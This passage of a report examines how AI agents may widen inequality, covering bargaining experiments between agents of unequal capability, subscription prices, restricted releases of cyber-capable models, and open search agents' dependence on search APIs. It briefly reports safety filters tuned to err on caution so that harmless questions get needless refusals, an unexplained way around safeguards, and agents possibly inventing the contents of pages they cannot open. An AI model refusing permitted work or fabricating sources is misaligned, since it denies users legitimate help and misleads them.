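*Agentic Interactions* (2026), an experiment by the economists Imas, Lee and Misra, suggests the opposite. They asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. People could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned a bigger bonus if their agents did well.

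The results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. The characteristics of the people who wrote the agents' instructions explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about those characteristics. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues what its user wants "machine fluency", and suggest that it could be a new source of inequality. A slide on better models reads "not much of a difference".

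The two experiments gave people very different reasons to write good instructions. Project Deal's participants answered a short interview, with no chance to rehearse, and one of them asked for an agent that talked like an unlucky cowboy. The people haggling over the Toyota had money at stake and could see what worked. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, also let people refine their instructions, for a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents. They found that principles from human negotiation theory remained crucial. So instructions probably matter when people work on them, and giving everyone the same model would not remove the advantage of those who write them well.

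### Other contests between unequal agents

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. Their baseline was two copies of DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with each other. When a weaker model replaced one of the copies, it paid 1–2% more as the buyer or received 7–14% less as the seller.

In Project Deal, by contrast, a stronger model helped buyers and sellers about equally. The 7–14% described as lost earnings is the fall in the sale price, so the loss as a share of profit would be larger. The percentages come from only 39 cases with an average payment of about $1.4 million, which suggests a few expensive properties dominate them.

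Weak agents also made more basic mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, agreed to prices above its user's budget at a rate of 11.8%, compared with 3% or less for the stronger models. These breaches happened only when the budget was below the retail price. Some test budgets were even below the seller's cost, and in those cases the right response was to walk away. A person with little money and a cheap agent would be most exposed to this mistake.

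These models are now old, but newer ones also gain from being more capable than their opponent, at least when both come from the same company. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts in which the buyer knew more than the seller about likely demand. A GPT-5.2 buyer facing a GPT-5-mini seller took 52.3% of the surplus, the total gain the two sides divide. With the roles reversed, the GPT-5-mini buyer took 35.2%.

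When models from different companies bargained, their capability poorly predicted which would gain more. Qwen3-Max, the most capable Alibaba model in the experiment, kept only 27.3% of the surplus when selling to the leading models from OpenAI and Google. Liang and Xu say their results qualify the lesson of Project Deal, whose agents all came from one company. In a market with models from several companies, a user could pay for a more capable model and still get a worse bargainer.

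Liang and Xu also varied how patient the instructions told each agent to be, and both agents knew both settings. Their main analysis explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that, or roughly 14% of the total. This is still more than ten times the contribution of model ability, which is another sign that instructions can matter.

### From colleagues to strangers

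Project Deal's participants worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and were trading with colleagues. One asked his agent to be nice because he did not want to seem like a haggler. Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive, and it gave everyone money to spend. Strangers negotiating a salary or a lease would have more reason to exploit a weak agent, but also more reason to check the deal before accepting it.

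The experiment also did not test web search. A search agent could have looked up what used folding bicycles sell for, and a Haiku agent with that information might have refused $38. Search could narrow the gap if weaker models mainly lack information, or widen it if stronger models search better or are harder to mislead with a page of false prices. Chen and colleagues found that a company's cheaper models tended to be easier to mislead.

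Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its better model earns people money, although it presents the result as a possible source of inequality. The random assignment and detailed statistics make the finding credible for these two models, but the size of the effect in other markets is much less certain.

### Agents for people who bargain badly

Agents could also reduce inequality. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that agents could give ordinary people the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could compare prices, negotiate terms or challenge an unfair charge for someone who lacks the time or confidence. The researcher Peyman Shahidi explains in MIT IDE's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that people use human intermediaries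 because hiring one is cheaper than doing the work oneself, or because the intermediary has expertise or more practice. He thinks agents suit the same transactions for the same reasons.

Project Deal can't test this argument because it had no group of people trading for themselves. Haiku users did worse than Opus users, but they may have done better than they would have alone. Without an agent, someone who hates haggling might never have offered the bicycle for sale. When Anthropic asked, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. This suggests that many found it useful, though AI company employees are probably easier to convince than most people.

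Agents could therefore make everyone better off and still widen the gap between people. Suppose a confident seller gets $60 for a bicycle and a shy one gets $30. If a premium agent raises the confident seller's price to $75 and a free one raises the shy seller's to $40, both gain, but the gap grows from $30 to $35. If both sellers had the premium agent, the gap might almost disappear. The Toyota experiment gives some reason to doubt that, since delegating to agents did not make results more equal there.

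People without an agent could lose if companies raise prices to recover what agents save other customers. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated this in a car rental market where language models played 200 customers, their assistants and six rental companies. Half the customers had assistants, which could cancel an unwanted extra before a deadline buried in the contract. Customers without assistants cancelled in time on 36% of rentals, compared with 97% for those whose assistants had permission to act.

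When the companies' behaviour was held fixed, assistants saved their users $13.70 a day. When the companies could respond, they raised daily rates and cut fees, and the saving fell to $8.70. About $3.70 of that came from users who completed a booking but would otherwise have taken taxis. Customers without assistants paid $0.38 a day more on average, with a margin of error of $0.94, so the simulation showed no clear harm to them.

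That result may not apply to real customers. The simulated customers read the contract terms on 82.5% of days, whereas field research has found that only 0.1–1% of shoppers do. In a variant where customers did not read the terms, those without assistants paid $5.60 a day more, but this estimate was also consistent with no effect.

Companies could also stop agents from helping. When customers had to cancel by phone, the success rate with an assistant dropped to 13%. Pattison and colleagues report that major platforms already restrict automated access in their terms of service. They argue that people should normally be able to use an agent for anything they are entitled to do online themselves.

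Sharp and colleagues discuss guaranteeing everyone access to an agent of sufficient quality, which they call "universal basic agency". This would help most with tasks where users don't compete with each other. An agent that correctly fills in a benefits claim is just as useful to its owner if someone else has a better one. In a negotiation, a minimum standard could prevent blunders. When models in Liang and Xu's experiment negotiated with copies of themselves, the weakest group agreed to loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations and the strongest group in none. Leading models from different companies made only three such deals in 1,440 negotiations with each other. But the user of a basic agent could still get a worse price when negotiating with someone who has a better one.

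## Who may use the strongest agents: prices and restricted releases

Anthropic chose at random who got the stronger agent in Project Deal. Outside the experiment, four barriers limit access. Some people can't afford a subscription or the charge for each use. Others live in countries where the developer doesn't offer the product or a government has barred it. Developers also vet customers and exclude anyone they haven't approved. Finally, they hold back particular features, so the public version of a model refuses requests that a vetted customer's version would carry out.

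Restrictions affect ordinary searchers to very different degrees. Someone researching pension rules is unaffected when an agent refuses to break into a computer, but she gets none of the benefits of a better model if she can't use it at all.

### From $200 a month to free

OpenAI's deep research became available to free users 81 days after it launched. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it launched on 2 February 2025 only for subscribers to the Pro plan, which cost $200 a month. Engadget's *OpenAI expands Deep Research to all paying ChatGPT users* reports that the company opened it to the cheaper Plus plan later that month and raised the Pro limit from 100 tasks to 120. On 24 April, according to the technology site Thurrott, OpenAI added a lightweight version and let free users try it. The Decoder, another technology site, lists the limits that applied from then on.

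| Tasks per month | Free | Plus ($20) | Pro ($200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 February 2025 | 0 | 10 | 120 |
| 24 April 2025 | 5 lightweight | 10 full, 15 lightweight | 125 full, 125 lightweight |

At launch, a Pro subscriber who used the whole allowance paid $2 per task. By late April, the price per task was 80 cents on both Plus and Pro, not counting the plans' other features. Pro subscribers therefore got more tasks than Plus subscribers at the same price per task.

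Free users got a lightweight version that performed slightly worse than the full one. OpenAI reported that it scored 45.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, compared with 51.5% for the full version. Usage limits differed much more, with Pro subscribers able to run 50 times as many tasks as free users. The free limit of five reports a month might be enough for someone choosing a washing machine, but not for a freelance journalist.

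It is harder to tell how large the gap is now. OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, updated in late November 2026, gives no number of tasks for any plan. It says that usage varies by plan, that a counter in the product shows how many tasks remain, and that the feature is not available in every country. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Pricing* described deep research only as "limited" on the free plan and "expanded" on Plus, so readers can't tell from those words whether the ratio is still 50 to one.

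### A gap that moved to newer models

Deep research is now an ordinary feature of ChatGPT, and people who pay more get other advantages. Prices now extend both lower and higher than before. OpenAI introduced a plan called Go that costs $8 a month, or less in some countries. Go offers more messages, uploads and images than the free plan, but the June price list shows no extra deep research for it. Go users may also see advertisements.

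OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* describes a new plan at $500 a month. It is the only Pro plan with Ultrafast, a mode for two of the company's newest models that uses up the subscriber's allowance eight times as quickly as the standard mode. The speed could matter when agents compete for the same flat or second-hand bicycle, though it won't make a report more accurate. The terms forbid account sharing, so people can't split the cost.

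In September, OpenAI also cut the allowance for new subscribers to the $200 plan without cutting the price. It said it did so because its models had become more efficient. If each task now uses less of the allowance, the smaller allowance may cover as much work as before, but subscribers cannot easily check whether it does.

The newest models reach free users late or never. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available on the $20 ChatGPT* reports that free users never received GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading model of OpenAI's previous generation. About a month after its launch, they got GPT-5.6 Luna, a lighter model. When Walters and colleagues tested Luna, it often answered without opening a web page.

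GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, reached OpenAI's $20 Plus plan within days of its launch on 3 September 2026. Subscribers could use limited amounts of it in OpenAI's work and coding tools, but not in ordinary chat. OpenAI had not then said whether free users would ever get it.

Google's prices follow a similar pattern. In October it made its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, available on its $20 plan but not to free users, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. About four weeks later it released a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, so $20 subscribers no longer had the company's best public model. The News International's *Google brings its most powerful AI model to paying subscribers* reports that the subscription that includes Carbon costs $100 a month in the United States.

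So the gap in access closed for the early 2025 product but reopened with its successors. A free user in late 2026 probably has a better research tool than a Pro subscriber had in February 2025, but Project Deal suggests that this user may still get a worse price when bargaining with someone who has a newer model.

### What one research task costs

Developers who build their own agents usually pay by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. They pay one price for tokens the model reads and another for tokens it writes. At $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, a research task in which the model reads 1 million tokens and writes 50,000 would cost $4 for reading and $1 for writing, or $5 in total.

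The table gives the same calculation at list prices from November and December 2026. The prices for Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic offers to the public, come from Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | One task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2.50 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, to 30 November | $2 | $10 | $2.50 |
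| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, scheduled from 1 December | $4 | $20 | $5.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, fast mode | $16 | $80 | $20.00 |

The same task would have cost $12.50 in June with the first version of Fable, so Anthropic's best public model is now a fifth cheaper. Google's price, however, was due to double when its introductory offer ended.

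Most of the 50,000 output tokens need not appear in the report, which would be very long if they did. Google also charges for the tokens Carbon uses to reason before it answers, and a search agent reasons before every query.

The reading cost is more likely to be an overestimate. An agent's input grows with each search, and the model must process the earlier pages again at every step. Developers charge less for this repeated text if they have stored it from the previous step, and Google launched Argon with a 95% discount on it. If 80% of the million tokens were repeats and the discount still applied after the price rise, the $5.00 task would cost $1.96. Search fees would be extra.

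How affordable these sums are depends on a person's pay. In a hypothetical example, two people each work 160 hours a month, one for $4,000 and the other for $200.

| Expense | Worker on $4,000 a month | Worker on $200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| One $5 research task | 12 minutes' pay | 4 hours' pay |
| A $20 monthly plan | 48 minutes' pay | 16 hours' pay |
| A $100 monthly plan | 4 hours' pay | 80 hours' pay |

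OpenAI claimed at launch that deep research did in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. If that is right, a $5 task could be worth buying even for the lower-paid worker, if it replaced more than four hours of paid work. For the better-paid worker, it only has to replace more than 12 minutes. She can afford to run a task that might not help, repeat it with a different model and throw away a bad report. He has to be fairly sure in advance that the report will be useful. He is also less able to pay for a second opinion, which is one way to catch a misleading answer.

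Companies sometimes charge less in poorer countries. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that the cheapest Indian plan with Carbon costs ₹6,500 a month. That is roughly $70 at the exchange rate Business Today used the same week, or about 30% less than in the United States. The gap between the two countries' average incomes is many times larger.

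Prices show who can afford an agent, but not who uses one. National statistics on AI use help only partly, because they usually count any use of a chatbot. A student who translates a paragraph once a week and an analyst who runs ten deep research tasks a day would both count as users.

### Three models that strangers could not use at first

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a leading model to a selected group before anyone else could pay for it. All three companies were worried about what hackers could do with the models.

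| Model | First users | Wider release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Nearly 50 partners, April 2026 | About 200 organisations by early June; the public got a related model that month |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Customers of its cybersecurity programme, 3 September | Subscribers on the $20 plan, within days |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Vetted cybersecurity partners, 30 September | Paying subscribers and developers, by 13 October |

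Anthropic's restriction was the longest and the best documented. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company says AI models can now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It therefore gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that would use the model to find flaws in their own systems. The original partners included Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, including power, water and telecommunications companies and healthcare providers.

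Two days before Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that the model was its first to reach the level of hacking ability the company calls "critical". The launch annoyed many paying customers, who had expected to get the model straight away. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reports that OpenAI's chief executive apologised and that the company reset subscribers' usage limits as compensation.

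Google first released Argon to members of its Fairwind programme, who must not share or resell their access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX, attributes the delay before the wider release to concern about misuse. Google also staggered the release of Carbon, giving it to cybersecurity professionals two weeks before paying customers. By November, Fairwind had 650 partners.

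Most people who could pay waited only about two months for a Mythos-class model, 13 days for Argon and a few days for Astra. The price barrier has lasted longer, since Google's free users still could not use Argon after the vetting requirement ended.

### Losing one function or the whole model

From April until June, Anthropic restricted access to the whole Mythos Preview model, so a doctor or a historian could not use it even for work that had nothing to do with attacks.

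That changed when Anthropic released two versions of its next model. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* explains that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is for the public. When its filters detect a potentially dangerous request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. It gave selected organisations access to Mythos, which has some of the filters removed.

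This kind of limit hardly affects someone planning a holiday or comparing pension rules. It has more effect on people whose questions are close to the forbidden subjects. A nurse who asks how a virus spreads, or a small business owner who asks whether a security flaw affects her website, may get the weaker model's answer to a harmless question. Anthropic admitted that it had set the filters to err on the side of caution. By the company's own count from early testing, Fable 5.2 makes about 55% fewer unnecessary blocks than the previous version.

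When Anthropic announced the second group of Glasswing members, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. It wanted them to be both strong and precise. Fable was on sale less than two weeks later. Anthropic may have had the filters nearly ready, and it seems to have settled for strong ones that were not yet precise. That was probably worth it for ordinary searchers, who got most of the model along with some needless refusals.

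By December 2026 the division between the two versions is well established. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that subscribers to Anthropic's Pro plan can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.2. Mythos 5.2 still requires approval, but more people can apply for it. An Anthropic help page describes a Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. Organisations that use Anthropic's programming interface or Enterprise plan can apply for any level, while people on individual paid plans can apply for one, Defense Access.

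The programme's newest members are U.S. public-sector security teams. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to approved teams through a section of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 30 November 2026).

### When a government shut everyone out

A government can suddenly bar foreigners from using a model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The order cited national security but gave no details, and Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around some of the safeguards.

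Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restored Fable worldwide after the government relaxed the controls, which the company announced on 30 June. Nobody could use Fable for 18 days, although customers around the world had already begun paying for it.

The order would have been hard to follow even if Anthropic had tried to sort its customers by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company could break such a rule even if no foreign employee opened the model, because an internal tool or autonomous agent might pass an employee's request to it automatically. A business that built its search agent on an American model would have to know the nationality of everyone whose questions the agent handled, or switch to another model.

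Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* reports that several Glasswing members, including the industrial security company Dragos, kept using Mythos Preview despite the order. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had been invited to join but learned in June that it could no longer have access. Anthropic did not explain how it had decided who kept access.

### Security and private gatekeeping

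A model that can find security flaws can help people repair them or exploit them. The argument for restricting access is that if defenders get the model first, they can fix their systems before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic reports that some of the organisations in its early programme found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. The consulting firm Booz Allen had one analyst review eight working systems with Mythos Preview in 12 days, and estimated that a larger team would have needed several months without it.

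These figures come from a company that sells the model and from one of its customers. A count of flaws also doesn't measure how serious they were or how many the organisations fixed. Still, fixing even a small fraction of the 129,000 would be a substantial benefit, and some of it reaches people outside the programme. The June group included companies and nonprofits whose code many others rely on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). When one of them repairs a widely used program, everyone who installs the update is safer.

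The benefit doesn't reach everyone. A hospital that runs its own old software gains nothing from repairs to other software, and it remains exposed if attackers obtain a similar model. The organisations invited in June came from about 15 countries, so most countries had none. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, which should help organisations without access more than inviting more large companies would.

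Restricted releases also raise the question of who should decide which organisations get access. Anthropic chose the members of Glasswing and declined to name those it added in June. It may have had a good reason, since a published list would show attackers which organisations were looking for security flaws. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company favoured good customers over organisations with greater need.

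A developer's commercial interests can also influence other limits. When Fable 5 launched, it had a hidden safeguard that made the model less useful to anyone who appeared to be building a rival. Anthropic can argue that a copy of the model might lack its safety filters. But the safeguard also protects the company from competition, and a user affected by mistake would not know they had anything to complain about.

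Companies can also restrict who tests a model's safety. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that the UK AI Security Institute took no part in testing Mythos 5.1 before its release, the first time Anthropic had left it out. If a company chooses both who may use a model and who may test it, the public has little besides the company's word that the model is dangerous enough to justify restricting it.

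A government would not necessarily make these decisions better. The June order came without a detailed explanation and cut off far more people than it named. Whoever decides, published criteria, written reasons for refusals and a way to appeal would better protect applicants without giving attackers access to the model. They would also have been more useful to ENISA than the notice that its invitation no longer stood.

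## Open search agents and their dependence on commercial search engines

The prices and access rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google matter less if people can get an equally good search agent elsewhere. Jin and colleagues warned of wider disparities only if search agents remain restricted to proprietary systems. The language model is no longer restricted in this way, because anyone can download a capable open-weight model and free software that turns it into a search agent. But most of these agents still get their search results from a company, and the owners of the pages they read increasingly block automated visitors.

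### What the open projects release

An "open" project may publish the software that runs the search loop, the model's trained parameters, the training code, the training data, or some combination of these.

DeerFlow and WebThinker, the open-source systems that Zhu and colleagues tested with false documents, are mainly software that users connect to a language model of their choice. Search-R1 offers trained models and the training code, so other groups can repeat the training and change the reward.

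*DR Tulu* (2025) describes an agent trained from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model from Alibaba. Its developers trained it to write long reports by scoring its answers against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain, and they revised the rubric during training. A small test in the paper shows why a fixed rubric can fail. The task was to write a survey of a research field, but the initial rubric required only a mention of the field's first paper, which a model could include in one sentence.

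The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's agent, which has 30.5 billion parameters but uses only 3.3 billion of them for each token, making it fast for its size. *OpenSeeker* (2026) starts from an Alibaba model of about the same size and also releases the agent's training data, so outsiders can see what it learned from.

The hardware an agent needs depends mostly on its model's total number of parameters, because the computer has to hold all of them in memory. A parameter normally takes up two bytes, or half a byte in a heavily compressed version. The table shows the resulting memory requirements for three models.

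| Model | Total parameters | Memory, normal format | Memory, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the basis of DR Tulu | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 30.5 billion | 61 GB | 15 GB |
| Qwen3.5-397B, one of the models Zhu and colleagues ran in DeerFlow and WebThinker | 397 billion | 794 GB | 199 GB |

A compressed Tongyi DeepResearch would fit on a good gaming graphics card with 24 GB of memory, although compression can make a model less accurate and the pages an agent reads take up additional memory. The largest model needs a server that few individuals own, so most people would pay a hosting company to run it. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so users can switch if one raises its price.

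### Scores beside proprietary systems

Many developers test their agents on BrowseComp, the collection of obscure questions that OpenAI used to compare its two versions of deep research.

| System | Date of score | Type | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research, full version | April 2025 | Proprietary | 51.5% |
| OpenAI deep research, lightweight version | April 2025 | Proprietary | 45.6% |
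| Tongyi DeepResearch | October 2025 | Open | 43.4% |
| Step 3.5 Flash, several agents working together | February 2026 | Open | 68.5% |

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* lists results on eight tests and claims that its agent outperforms OpenAI's o3 model. On BrowseComp, however, the agent scored slightly below the lightweight version that OpenAI had begun offering free users six months earlier.

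*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, reports a much higher score, but on only 200 of the BrowseComp questions. Chance alone could move a result from a sample that small by about six percentage points either way. OpenAI's figures were also ten months old by then, so the table doesn't show that open agents had overtaken proprietary ones.

StepFun also compared its model, Step 3.5 Flash, with Google's proprietary Gemini deep research product on ResearchRubrics, a test that grades long research reports against lists of criteria. Step 3.5 Flash scored 65.3 and the Gemini product scored 63.69. StepFun ran the comparison itself, and a lead of 1.6 points is too small to show which is better, but the scores suggest that the two were close.

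*DRBench Pro* (November 2026) compared research agents on professional questions. An agent built from the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash and LangChain's free Open Deep Research software beat OpenAI's o3 Deep Research on a sample of 24 cases. The OpenAI system dates from 2025, so the result is consistent with open agents matching proprietary ones after a delay. The survey *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) also concludes that open-weight agents trail closed systems only slightly.

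None of these scores measures whether the citations support the claims. In the PwC audit, the older open-weight models mostly failed to produce usable citations.

### A delay of about four months

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best proprietary ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated the delay at three months.

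The estimate comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score of general capability. It does not specifically measure how well a model searches. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. The margins of error overlap, so the models may be equally capable.

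The gap looks larger in points than in months. On average it was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a similar impression using a different index. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

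The delay also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a test of assembling furniture from photographs. The delay for web research could be shorter or longer than four months.

### The parts of an agent

A search agent depends on a language model, the software that runs the loop, a search engine that finds pages, and permission to open those pages. The open agent in *DRBench Pro* used an open-weight model and open software but got its search results from Tavily, a commercial service. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, DeerFlow and WebThinker relied on Serper, another commercial service, which sells Google's results. Tavily and Serper are search APIs, interfaces through which a program sends queries and receives results.

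The software used to run a model can strongly affect its score. In *DRBench Pro*, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 11.67 points higher overall with LangChain's software than with the researchers' own research framework. In StepFun's comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 50.1 in a simple search loop, 13.6 points below Google's finished research product. StepFun attributes the lower score to the model searching too little and relying on its memory.

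People can also combine open software with a proprietary model. *OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a free library that lets an agent write small programs to search, read and sort sources instead of running one search at a time. In tests, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, took less time, used fewer tokens and gave more accurate answers on BrowseComp with the library than with its built-in search, but did slightly worse on WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts at once.

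The search engine is the hardest part to replace. A person can download a model once and keep it for years, but a web index (the stored copy of web pages that a search engine looks through) goes out of date within days. A good search engine also makes a large difference to the answers, as Jin and colleagues found when they connected their agents to Google. Each query to a search API costs money. At an assumed price of $5 per 1,000 queries, a report that takes 100 searches would cost 50 cents, even if the model runs on the user's own computer. The API provider also sees every query, so running the model at home doesn't keep the research private.

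### Renting results from Microsoft and Google

Microsoft used to sell Bing search results directly to developers. In August 2025 it retired the Bing Search API and pointed customers to a service within its cloud platform that supplies search results to AI agents. Developers who wanted the raw results for their own models had to find another supplier.

Some of those suppliers collect results from Google without its permission. Google sued one of them, SerpApi, in December 2025. Google's *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping* accuses SerpApi of disguising its bots, getting around security measures and reselling content that Google licenses from others. SerpApi (2026) replies that Google is trying to control access to public pages, and that developers, AI companies and researchers depend on that access.

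Google based its claims on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that bans bypassing technical protections for copyrighted work. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed every claim on 20 July 2026. PPC Land reports that she found Google's anti-bot system did not protect copyrighted work in the way the law requires. It also reports that Google can't revive its claims about search results without copyrighted content, but could try again over results that contain it.

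Google filed a new complaint in August. Search Engine Journal reports that it described licensing deals, including one that requires Google to make reasonable efforts to protect a partner's content. The judge found this complaint deficient too. *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit* (Weld, 2026) reports that Google had not said enough for the court to infer that the content was creative enough for copyright protection. *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (Schwartz, 2026) reported on 10 November that the judge had given Google 21 days to amend the complaint again.

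So far the case favours SerpApi and the agents that depend on services like it, but the judge has only rejected particular claims under one law and has not declared scraping lawful. Google could respond with better technical defences, which might raise the cost of collecting its results even if it never wins in court. An open agent that relies on such a service can therefore lose its main source of information because of a dispute that its developers are not part of.

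### What the American court ordered

Competition law could provide a more dependable supply of search results. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in general search. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, explains that the final judgment, from December 2025, requires Google to share data from its web index and about its users' searches with "qualified competitors". Google must also supply them with search results for a limited time. The law firm Winston & Strawn notes that competitors may not train large language models on those results.

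Companies that build search agents care most about whether they may use the results for grounding, which means giving them to a language model to base its answer on. In November 2026, a technical committee that advises the court said that Google could share syndicated results with generative AI companies while blocking grounding (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). If the final terms include that block, an AI company could show Google's results to people but could not feed them to its agent, so the order's syndication provisions would do little for search agents.

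None of this was working by late autumn. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that on 30 October, nearly a year after his final order, Judge Mehta expressed concern that preparations were dragging on. A few days earlier, Google had told the court that the government's proposals went beyond the order (Dreid, 2026, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which published advice for the technical committee, had warned that Google has an incentive to exploit procedural ambiguities and to comply in ways that technically meet the rules but work badly.

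An appeals court could also overturn the order. Both sides have appealed, and Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that they jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. Google argues that it earned its dominant position.

### What the European Union requires

The European Union has gone further, at least formally. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a binding decision specifying how Google must share search data under the Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest digital platforms. Google had wanted to exclude AI chatbots, but the decision includes those that offer search. Sharing must begin in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), although Google can still challenge the decision in court.

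The data are records of what people typed, which results they saw and what they clicked. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page, a rival can use these records to improve how its own engine interprets queries and ranks pages. The rival does not get Google's ranking technology, and it may not use the data to train a general-purpose AI model or to copy Google's results systematically. The records are at least seven days old when the rival receives them. The decision therefore helps companies build better search engines, but it doesn't give agents a search tool they can use today.

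The main dispute was over rare queries. Google's original privacy method removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries from the data. Such queries can reveal who typed them, but they are also the ones small search engines have the least experience with. The European Commission settled on removing queries with rare terms and placing each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. Recipients must also pass an independent audit every year.

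The price should be manageable, because Google may charge only for the extra cost of sharing plus a reasonable return, except in special circumstances. The eligibility rules are a bigger obstacle. A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have offered a search service there for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. Neither a university group that publishes an open agent nor someone running one at home would qualify. They would benefit only if a qualifying company used the data to improve its search engine and then sold or gave them access to that engine.

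### Pages that agents cannot open

Even when a search engine lists a page, the page's owner can refuse to let an agent open it. Many website owners use a published file to ask automated visitors to stay away, but a program can ignore it, so some owners now block them. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a scheme that lets publishers charge crawlers for each visit.

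Publishers have reasons to block agents. Agarwal and Sen showed that AI Overviews reduce visits to outside websites, and a deep research system may read dozens of pages without showing anyone an advertisement. But each block leaves an agent with less to read, and the agent may make up the contents of pages it cannot open, as Shambaugh suspected had happened with his blog.

Large companies can often pay for access to websites' content. Google, for example, has a licensing deal with Reddit, whose discussions are a common source for practical questions. In October 2025 Reddit (2025) sued SerpApi, two other data-collection companies and the AI search company Perplexity, accusing them of bypassing protections on its content on an industrial scale. If websites license their pages mainly to companies that can afford it, proprietary agents will have access to more pages than open ones, even when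 the models are equally good.

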